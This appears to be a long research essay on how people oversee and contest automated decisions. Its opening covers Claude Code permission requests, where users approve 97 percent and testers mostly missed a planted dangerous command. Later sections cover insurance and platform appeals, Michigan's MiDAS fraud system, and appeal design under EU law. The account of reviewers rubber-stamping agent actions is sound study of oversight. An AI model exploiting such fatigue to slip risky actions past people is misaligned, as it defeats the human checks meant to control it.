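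Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it and see whether it works. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract may have to read every clause to check it for mistakes.

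An agent can also involve the user by stopping to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Offering alternatives is a form of scaffolding, but the study does not report how often people rejected the approach the agent would otherwise have taken.

### Approving actions without reading them

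Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This supports the suspicion that people approve many requests without checking them. But it could be sensible if 97 percent of the requests are harmless, so the approval rate, like professionals' override rates, doesn't show on its own whether people are making good decisions.

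To see how people respond to a harmful request, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved, replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the request.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles alert fatigue in doctors. The results also suggest that most testers never noticed the danger. If so, the problem was over-reliance rather than reluctance to object.

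The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The code was not theirs, and although they knew someone was evaluating them, they did not know the test was about permissions. The company also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly.

Users adjust their permission settings, often to avoid being asked for approval. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. Yan's participants mostly told their agent to ask, but they faced fewer than 20 requests, while a developer may face hundreds.

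People are much more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission. A plan gives users something to compare with what they had in mind, and rejecting it early saves undoing the work later. Users may also reject a plan to refine it, so 39 percent may overstate the share they thought were wrong. Still, the people who approve single commands so readily evidently aren't reluctant to overrule the agent in general.

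### What outside evidence adds

Few outsiders can check these figures. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 leading agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its data, but other researchers would need the underlying logs to test its explanation.

The outside studies Anthropic cites cover only parts of the question. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which is consistent with the rise in automatic approval but does not show that they monitor the agent more closely. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

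Yan's experiment is a better check on how people respond to permission requests. With ordinary prompts, its participants refused about 60 percent of overreaching actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Those actions were easy to understand, while the testers had to recognise a dangerous line of code. Overreaching actions also made up more than a third of the requests, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas a tester saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones. Both results are consistent with people reviewing requests well when there are few of them and the consequences are clear, but an experiment would have to vary the number of requests and the clarity of their consequences separately to confirm this.

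### Why people readily change a thermostat

People hesitate much less to override a smart thermostat. The device sets the temperature from a schedule, from past behaviour or, in some energy-saving schemes, on instructions from the electricity company. Someone who feels too hot turns it down. She doesn't need to know how the software arrived at 26 degrees, and she doesn't doubt her own judgement, because nobody knows better than she does whether she is comfortable.

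She feels uncomfortable, so she knows at once that she disagrees with the setting. The control is on the wall or on her phone, and the display changes as soon as she touches it. The room takes longer to cool, but she soon feels the air moving and knows that the change has worked. If she sets the temperature too low, she can raise it again.

Discomfort regularly gives people a reason to change a thermostat's default setting. A profiled feed rarely causes such obvious discomfort, because people don't notice the absence of posts they never saw. Before the Dutch ruling, the feed's control was also hard to find, and its effect lasted only until the app reset.

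Users of AI agents notice some problems much sooner than others. A slow or stuck agent annoys them immediately, so they often interrupt it. A request to approve a command that will delete the wrong folder causes no discomfort, and approving it is the quickest way to continue. If the request showed the folder's name, the number of files in it and a warning that no backup existed, users could see the harm in time to prevent it. But if every harmless command came with a similar warning, they would probably stop reading the warnings.

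## How often people appeal automated decisions, and why many do not

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan can't change the decision herself. She has to appeal, usually to the same insurer. Good records of appeals exist for health insurance in the United States and social media in the European Union. Both mix decisions made by software and by people, so they are better evidence about appeals in general than about appeals against algorithms.

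### Health insurance denials in the United States

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses figures that insurers report to the US government. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. Members get their cover either directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or through a private Medicare Advantage plan.

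The marketplace figures are for bills sent after treatment, while the Medicare figures are for prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides beforehand whether to cover a treatment. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Insurance | Denials | Appeals per 1,000 denials | Share of appeals that succeeded at least in part | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | About 85 million | 3 | About a third | 1 |
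| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 115 | 81% | 93 |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 | 64 | 29% | 18 |

The success rate for marketplace appeals is approximate. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of appealed denials, but its totals work out to 63 percent.

The tiny appeal rate for marketplace plans makes people look more reluctant to appeal than they are, because it includes denials that did not need an appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5 percent were that the treatment was not medically necessary. The denial of a duplicate bill does not need to be appealed. If a clinic leaves information out of a claim and then sends a corrected one, the insurer may pay the new claim, but the original stays in the data as a denial that nobody appealed.

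A prior authorisation denial can stop a patient from getting treatment at all, which gives her more reason to object, and her doctor can appeal for her. Both factors may help explain why appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, though even there people left 88.5 percent of denials in place.

More recent figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, large insurers reversed 67 percent of the non-urgent denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it is not necessarily a fall from 81 percent. Insurers were only required to publish percentages, not the number of appeals, so one that reports reversing 0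 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

None of these figures measures how many denials were automated. According to KFF, insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows little about. Half of non-urgent prior authorisation requests in 2025 got an answer within about a day, and KFF thinks this is probably because insurers are using more technology, including AI. But the speed of an answer doesn't show whether a person or a program refused the request.

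### Social media decisions in the European Union

The Digital Services Act lets people contest a platform's decision with the platform itself and then take the dispute to an independent body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions with the platforms over about two years, and that platforms reversed around 30 percent of them. To calculate an appeal rate, we would also need the number of decisions that users could have contested.

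Far fewer people go on to appeal to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users and covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could consider about half of them. The table shows how many it could judge by looking at the content.

| What the user objected to | Disputes it could consider | Decisions after seeing the content | Share in which it disagreed with the platform |
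|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed their content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up content that may break its rules | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended their account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Overall, the centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it saw the content. In 72 percent of its decisions, the platform did not provide the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Counting these default decisions as reversals would raise the rate to 88 percent, but nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases.

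Platforms therefore influence which cases get a proper review. If a platform sent the centre content mainly when it expected to win, the reversal rate would be lower than in a random sample of disputes. The centre saw the content in so few account suspension cases that the 35 percent figure is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

These figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their decisions to a public database and state whether they used automation. If each entry also included the result of any appeal, researchers could compare how often people contest the two kinds of decision.

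### What a high reversal rate shows

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims. Ten people appeal, and reviewers reverse 6 of those denials, so the reversal rate is 60 percent. If the reviewers are right in all ten cases, the number of wrong denials could still be anywhere from 6 to 996, or 0.6 to 99.6 percent of the total, because nobody has checked the other 990.

The same calculation for Medicare Advantage puts the share of denials that were wrong between about 9 and 98 percent. The higher appeal rate raises the minimum, but the data still can't show whether most denials were wrong.

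The evidence is mixed on whether people with the strongest cases are the ones who appeal, so the remaining denials may not be mostly correct. Some figures from traditional Medicare fit that pattern. People appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies and won 64 percent of those appeals, while they appealed 20 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26 percent. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6 percent) and the lowest reversal rate (51 percent). People with strong cases may also be too ill to appeal, or never learn that they can.

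A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake, either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case, the insurer was right to refuse on the evidence it had, even though the patient should have had the treatment. In social media disputes, the Appeals Centre Europe reviewers check whether a platform followed its own policies, not whether those policies are fair.

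When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans do not have this automatic review. According to KFF, a federal inspector's office has suggested that it may make Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at appeals, which could help explain why they reverse more denials than the other plans do.

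A random audit would narrow the range. The insurer in the example could pick 100 of the 990 unappealed denials at random and have the same reviewers examine them. If they found 15 mistakes, the best estimate would be that 15 percent of the 990 denials, or about 150, were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 23 percent. Adding the 6 reversed denials would bring the total to around 155. Appeals would have corrected only about 4 percent of these, despite the 60 percent reversal rate.

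The auditors would need to contact the people affected as well as read their files. Someone who appeals can send a payslip or a doctor's letter that the insurer never saw. An audit of the original files alone would miss mistakes that only such evidence could reveal, and so would overstate how many of the unappealed denials were correct.

### How Michigan's fraud system failed people who could appeal

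Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The software could also decide cases and collect the money, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. One of the agency's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, which they saw as too harsh.

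MiDAS compared benefit claims with the earnings that employers reported every three months. If an employer didn't list earnings by week, the software spread the total evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would record $500 in earnings for each week, so she would appear to have been paid while claiming to be unemployed.

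The software then sent her a questionnaire. From that point, each failure to respond moved the case forward.

| What the agency sent | Time to respond | What happened if the person did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire about the suspected fraud | 14 days by post, 10 days online | The agency found that she had committed fraud |
| A fraud finding | 30 days to appeal to a judge | The agency demanded repayment, a penalty and interest |
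| A demand for payment | – | The agency took tax refunds, then part of her wages |

People who had chosen paperless communication received a generic email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so many people had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to log in. The agency did not try to check whether addresses were current, and MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier letters had been returned.

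Replying to the questionnaire did not always help. It asked people whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The software marked anyone who answered "I needed the money" to the second question as guilty of fraud, even if they had answered no to the first.

The agency sent the fraud finding as two notices with the same title and form number but different contents and, often, different case numbers. Neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted deliberately, or mentioned that she could appeal late if she had a good reason. In a separate ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

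The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she had probably stopped living, and a later notice came back undelivered. She then gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, and it sent its fraud finding there but did not resend the questionnaire. Davison said she first learned of the accusation when the agency took her tax refund, though she admitted that she didn't check her mail consistently. She appealed late and won. Staff names appear beside almost every step in her file, so their involvement did not prevent the mistake.

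The agency told another claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024, almost nine years after the litigation began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

### What reviewers found in cases nobody appealed

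People who did appeal usually won. Michigan's Auditor General said that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to the radio network Michigan Public (2016). It is unclear exactly how many people appealed. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but that figure included other kinds of appeals.

After a lawsuit, the agency agreed to review its old fraud findings. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reports the results for those that nobody had appealed.

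| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the software, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

These figures are useful because they include unappealed cases, which reversal rates normally leave out. The people who appealed had a higher success rate, so their cases may have been somewhat stronger. But more than two-thirds of the findings that people had left in place were also unsound, so a failure to appeal was not a reliable sign of guilt.

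A reversal did not prove that someone had claimed honestly. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to answer the questionnaire. In those cases, the agency had never had adequate grounds for a fraud finding, whether or not the person had committed fraud. The statement that nobody had appealed these cases also comes only from SBAM, although the agency's own interim figures are similar. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave a reversal rate of 47.5 percent for the cases it had reviewed that year.

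Even in this well-documented case, the automated share is disputed. SBAM's figures imply that software decided 64 percent of the cases. The agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its findings might have resulted from what the people suing it called "auto-adjudication". SBAM and the agency may have been using different definitions, because either staff or software could carry out most stages of a case, and staff who decided a case could be following the same fixed rules as the software.

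Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the widely cited 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of only some of the cases. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies that rate to more than 60,000 findings, but the first cases reviewed may not resemble the rest. Treating a reversal rate as an error rate raises much the same problem.

Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused by the system, also writes that the agency treats a finding as final if nobody appeals within 30 days, even if the person never received it. After that, the merits of the case can't be heard. A person whose notice never arrives can therefore lose the right to appeal before she knows she has it.

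### Why people do not appeal

Many people do not know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought they had no such right. Only one in ten of those who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had formally appealed. In Europe, Appeals Centre Europe criticised platforms for doing too little to tell users about their rights, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

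In the survey, 58 percent of people on Medicare knew about independent review, compared with 34 percent of people with marketplace plans. People also appeal Medicare Advantage denials far more often than marketplace denials. Knowledge may be part of the reason, but the two groups also differ in age, in the kind of denial they face and in whether a doctor is likely to appeal for them. The survey asked only about independent review, and someone who has never heard of it may still know that they can complain to their insurer.

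Others may expect an appeal to fail, or to achieve nothing even if it succeeds. Blanche Jackson won her appeal against a fraud finding in Michigan, but Michigan Public reported that the state still said she owed $4,000. In Europe, platforms do not have to follow the decisions of Appeals Centre Europe. The centre hears from frustrated users every week and often can't tell them whether a platform has acted. People who hear stories like these could reasonably think an appeal is less likely to succeed, and less likely to help them if it does.

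Appealing can take considerable effort. Someone who travelled to Michigan's fraud hearings told FOX 17 that people took time off work to attend in person and learned on arrival that the case had been dismissed. Winning a dispute over a social media post takes less work, but Appeals Centre Europe needed 65 days on average to decide a case. By then, a post about an election or a concert may no longer matter to the person who wrote it.

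Fear of retaliation is harder to measure. A benefit claimant who challenges an agency may need the same agency to approve her next payment, and a patient may worry about annoying the doctor whose help she needs with the paperwork. People with this fear are unlikely to admit it in a survey run by the organisation they fear. An outside researcher who promised confidentiality would get more reliable answers.

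People's own explanations can also be incomplete. Cahoo said she did not know about the fraud questionnaire in her online account. Records showed that someone had checked the account 22 times after the agency posted the questionnaire and before it found her guilty, though this does not prove that she saw it. She also admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails and did not always read its letters. Someone who says "I didn't know" may never have received a notice, may have left it unopened, or may have read it without understanding that they could appeal. Correcting the address on file would only help people who never received the notice, and a clearer subject line would only help those who didn't open it.

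Surveys are a good way to find out what people currently know and which obstacles they remember, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without an obstacle. If 400 of 1,000 people say they did not appeal because they didn't know they could, telling them will not necessarily produce 400 appeals, because some may then find the form too long and others may decide that the refusal was fair. Experiments with appeal forms and reminders can measure the effect of removing a single obstacle.

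### Whether people appeal less when software decides

The records from insurers and platforms do not separate decisions made by software from those made by human officials, so they can't be used to tell whether people are less willing to challenge software. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation don't answer this either, because a person can distrust an algorithm's advice without believing that an appeal against its decision would succeed.

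People could plausibly appeal automated decisions either less or more often than human ones. Felstiner and colleagues argued that people need to hold someone responsible before they have a grievance, and it may be harder to blame a program than a rude official. People may also assume that software treats everyone alike and makes no exceptions. On the other hand, they may think a program overlooked something a human reviewer will notice, or find it less awkward to contradict a machine than a caseworker they will meet again.

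Even records that separated automated decisions from human ones could be misleading. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 85 percent of the findings made by software but only 44 percent of those that had gone to an investigator. If people had appealed the software's findings more often, this could have been because more of those findings were wrong. People's attitude to software also can't affect how they respond to a decision unless they know software made it.

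An experiment could avoid both problems by sending people the same refusal, with the same reasons, and randomly telling them that either software or a caseworker had made it. Everyone would need the same appeal form, the same human reviewer and something real to gain. The researchers should count the appeals people submit, and also ask people whether they would appeal and whether they think the refusal is wrong. Fewer appeals against software could mean that more people believed the refusal was right, or that more people thought it was wrong but gave up anyway, and these would need different remedies.

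## Building an appeal process people can use

An appeal can fail at any of several stages. The person affected must learn about the decision, understand the reason for it, obtain evidence and file the appeal. Someone must then review the appeal, carry out the remedy and fix whatever caused the mistake.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways an appeal can fail. People may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence they can use to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face reviewers who have no published standards. Or they may win and find that nothing changes. Stewart argues that most research and regulation addresses only the first of these. The list assumes people know about the decision, but some of those accused by Michigan's fraud software did not.

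### Telling people what happened and why

People in Michigan could lose the right to appeal because of a notice they never received. An agency can reduce this risk by sending each notice in at least two ways, such as by post and text message, and stating at the top that the agency has stopped a payment or made an accusation. It can also treat a returned letter as a failed notice and start counting the time to appeal only once a notice has reached the person. These remedies are based on what went wrong in Michigan rather than on an experiment.

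Even when people receive a notice, it may not give them a reason they can use. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter from their city accusing them of renting to tourists illegally and mentioning a possible fine of up to 21,750 euros. In the scenario, they had six weeks to object by phone. They also saw an information sheet about the software behind the accusation. The sheet listed the factors that had raised their risk score, such as their street (+3.87) and an anonymous report (+2.5).

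All the participants wanted to know why the software had flagged them, but the list of factors did not explain it. One said, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to know what he or she had actually done wrong. How people should respond would depend on the reason. Someone with a licence could send a copy, but someone who had never rented out the property would have to prove that no tourists had stayed there. Some participants began to question the software itself only when they imagined being flagged without ever having rented out the property.

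People who knew more about AI also wanted details about the data and the model, while those who knew little were mostly uninterested because they did not know how they would use that information. A city could put the specific accusation and the evidence for it in the letter, and offer the technical details separately. Participants were imagining their reactions, though, and Amsterdam never deployed the system that inspired the letter.

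### What a counterfactual explanation lets people contest

Organisations can also give a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask when such a statement gives someone grounds to contest a decision. They set a fairly low bar. To trigger a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, though overturning the decision could require more evidence.

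In one example, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired if he had another year of experience, or if he were white. The explanation about experience helps him plan his next application, but only the one about race gives him grounds to contest the rejection. An employer that chooses which explanation to send has an obvious reason to choose the one about experience.

A statement can also show that a generally accurate model does not fit a particular person. Yaojun, a vegan, learns that a hospital's model would not have put him at high risk of chronic fatigue if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The statement helps him challenge the prediction if he knows enough about diet and his illness to see why it matters.

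Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find errors in the data. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her the highest ratio it would accept, she could work out that hers was already below it. But it might tell her something else, such as how much larger her deposit would need to be. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply show her its records and ask whether they were correct.

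Checking for discrimination could require many statements. An employer's model might reject a Black woman but accept a white man with the same application, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not alter the decision. If each characteristic has two values, there are 3 combinations of changes to test for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose which changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the system. This would make it harder for an organisation to hide an awkward result, but it would cost more than sending everyone a single automatic explanation.

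### Giving people evidence they can use

Stewart studied 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to see whether access to evidence was associated with winning. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access succeeded in 101 of 109. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11, or 1 of 13 according to another table in the paper. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed.

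As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers may refuse cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to persuade a judge to grant them access. Stewart was also the only person who classified the cases. When access was unclear, Stewart counted people as having some if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with stronger cases can probably do this more easily, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

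Evidence is also of little use if the law does not allow the claim. In six of the cases, people had full access to evidence about an online platform's algorithm but still lost. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims about content their users post.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that made the decision. They would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to see whether the result changed. In one hypothetical example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She could use this result in an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

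Fifty tests would cover every combination of five two-valued characteristics, but six would require 63. A higher limit would make it easier to copy the model or work out private information about other people. Stewart also proposes that the organisation automatically run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests. This would help people who don't know what to try, but it could miss the combination that matters.

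The results could also be hard to interpret. If Maria changed only her graduation year, her application might show a 2011 graduate with jobs from the 1990s, and the model could be responding to that mismatch. An organisation might also make its test system behave better than the one it uses for real decisions, so Stewart suggests that regulators carry out unannounced checks.

Many people would need much less than this. If an agency has recorded someone's income incorrectly, they need to see the figure, its source and the rule the agency applied. They can then send a payslip without having to test the software.

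### Making an appeal easy to file

Even people with good evidence may not know what they are allowed to dispute. An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, asks on what grounds someone can contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended. A person might object to the data, the decision or the use of an algorithm at all.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) examined appeals that people wrote against social media moderation decisions. Besides disputing the decision, people questioned the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. A form that only lets people report factual errors would leave out most of these complaints.

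A better appeal form could let people indicate whether a fact is wrong, the decision ignores something about their situation, or they object to the rule or the software. Reviewers can usually deal with the first two objections. If they can't change the rule, the form should make that clear and direct complaints about it to someone who can. Otherwise people may spend weeks on an appeal that the reviewer has no authority to grant.

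People who know the reason for a decision still need a good appeal form. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, because the company had a "real name" policy at the time. Someone in his position needs a way to send proof of his name more than he needs a longer explanation.

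People may also need help from another person. In the interviews about holiday rentals, participants wanted to discuss the decision with officials and get support from the city and from others in the same situation. Some would have considered legal advice, depending on its cost and the size of the fine. An agency could provide some of this help by putting a case worker's phone number on the notice and letting people start an appeal by phone.

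These interviews show what people would like, but not whether providing it would lead more of them to appeal. To find out, an agency could randomly choose some refused claimants to receive a form with their details already filled in and a call from a case worker. It should count both the appeals people file and the wrong decisions reviewers correct, because a simpler form could mainly attract people who were correctly refused.

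### Whether people find the review fair

Most experiments on appeals measure how fair people think the process is. A review that seems fair can still leave errors in place, and the following studies did not test whether reviewers corrected them.

In a large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several ways of appealing content moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

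Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found a more positive result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the rejection, whether a human expert oversaw the process, and whether Kim could appeal. Some participants read that Kim could contest the initial decision, and others that Kim could contest the decision-maker.

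Participants rated the process as fairer when Kim could appeal, but the type of appeal made no significant difference to this overall rating. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, while human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed. The benefits of an appeal were limited, judging by the average ratings of Kim's voice and influence.

| What participants rated, from −3 to 3 | No appeal | Kim could contest the initial decision | Kim could contest the decision-maker |
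|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Whether Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All six ratings are below zero. Participants thought an appeal gave Kim more of a voice, but still not much of one. The rating that improved most was whether the bank could correct its decision, which is unsurprising because an appeal is a request for a correction.

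The two experiments' results might differ because participants in the loan study read about an appeal that someone else could make, whereas the moderation study examined people's own experience of contesting a decision. People may find the possibility of an appeal more reassuring than writing one, much as the option to adjust a forecast can raise acceptance before anyone uses it. Because one study concerned loans and the other social media posts, testing this explanation would require an experiment that used the same decision for both groups.

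### Who should decide the appeal

Human involvement had more effect in a later study. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Some read that software made the decision alone, while others read that it only flagged possible cases for a person, who evaluated them and made the final decision.

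People who read about a human decision-maker thought the process was more capable and well-intentioned, and rated its fairness about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. But they still doubted that the city cared about their interests. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its goodwill at −0.49 on average, compared with −1.68 when the software decided alone.

The person's role may explain why this result differs from the loan study's. In the loan study, a human expert supervised the software and stepped in when it was unsure, while in the rental study a person made every final decision. But the studies also used different questions and a different kind of decision, so the role may not be the reason. A bank that adds a supervisor to an automated process may not make it seem fairer to customers.

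People often prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because they expect a human to be easier to influence. In an online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly. This does not mean that human reviewers are more accurate. A reviewer who is open to persuasion might notice an important fact that the software missed, but might also grant a weak appeal because the letter was moving.

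To correct errors, reviewers need evidence that the software did not have and the authority to act on it. Allegheny County's call screeners had such evidence. A reviewer who sees only the software's score and the original data has much less reason to disagree. Reviewers could also read the appeal and write down their own answer before seeing the software's. In the experiment with meal pictures, asking people for their answer first was one of the steps that reduced over-reliance.

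Published standards would help people judge whether they have a good case and make it easier to notice when two reviewers treat similar cases differently. An agency could then test its reviewers by mixing a few past cases with known answers into their work. It should count both the wrong decisions they leave in place and the right ones they reverse, which a satisfaction survey would not measure.

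### Carrying out the remedy and fixing the system

Blanche Jackson won her appeal in Michigan, but winning did not clear her debt. To prevent this, a successful appeal should automatically stop any collection, restore missed payments and correct every record that contains the error. The agency should also tell the person when each step will be complete and whom to call if it isn't.

An agency can limit the damage by waiting for the appeal's result before it takes any money. Someone who loses might then have more to repay, so the agency should let people choose between keeping their payments during the appeal and receiving any missed payments later.

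A single successful appeal may also reveal the same mistake in many other cases. If reviewers find that Michigan's way of averaging earnings made someone appear to have worked while she was unemployed, the agency can search for everyone whose earnings the software treated the same way. Suppose 5 people appeal successfully, and a search finds another 900 with the same error. Correcting all 905 decisions does far more good than waiting for the other 900 people to appeal.

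This requires reviewers to record why they reversed a decision, for example because of wrong data, missing evidence, an unsuitable rule or a software fault. The workarounds that Polish clerks used for homeless people left no such record.

Engineers still need to investigate before they change the software. Huang and Grote note that one person's case does not prove that the system discriminates against her whole group, even if she would have received a different decision as a member of another group. Stewart likewise treats individual tests as a possible reason to begin a wider investigation, rather than a replacement for one.

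### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision, as it may for decisions about benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

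In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Stewart notes that the court did not settle whether people have a right to test the system. According to Pursuit, official GDPR guidance suggests that organisations should review contested decisions internally, while researchers who study how people use computers tend to favour a more interactive process.

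The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, including some that help decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain harmful decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, but it does not create an appeal process. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

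Since February 2024, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Act's rules on appeals. It objected that users did not appear able to explain why they disagreed or provide supporting evidence. The finding illustrates how a platform can offer an appeal button without letting people make their case.

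### Can an appeal process protect a bad system?

In a 2021 article on human oversight, Green argues that people often cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, so these policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it and shift the blame to the person who failed to catch its mistakes. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

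The objection applies to appeals too. An agency could defend software that wrongly refuses thousands of people by pointing out that each of them can appeal. The loan experiment adds to this concern, because participants rated the process more highly when it included a right to appeal, even though all of them read that the bank had rejected Kim.

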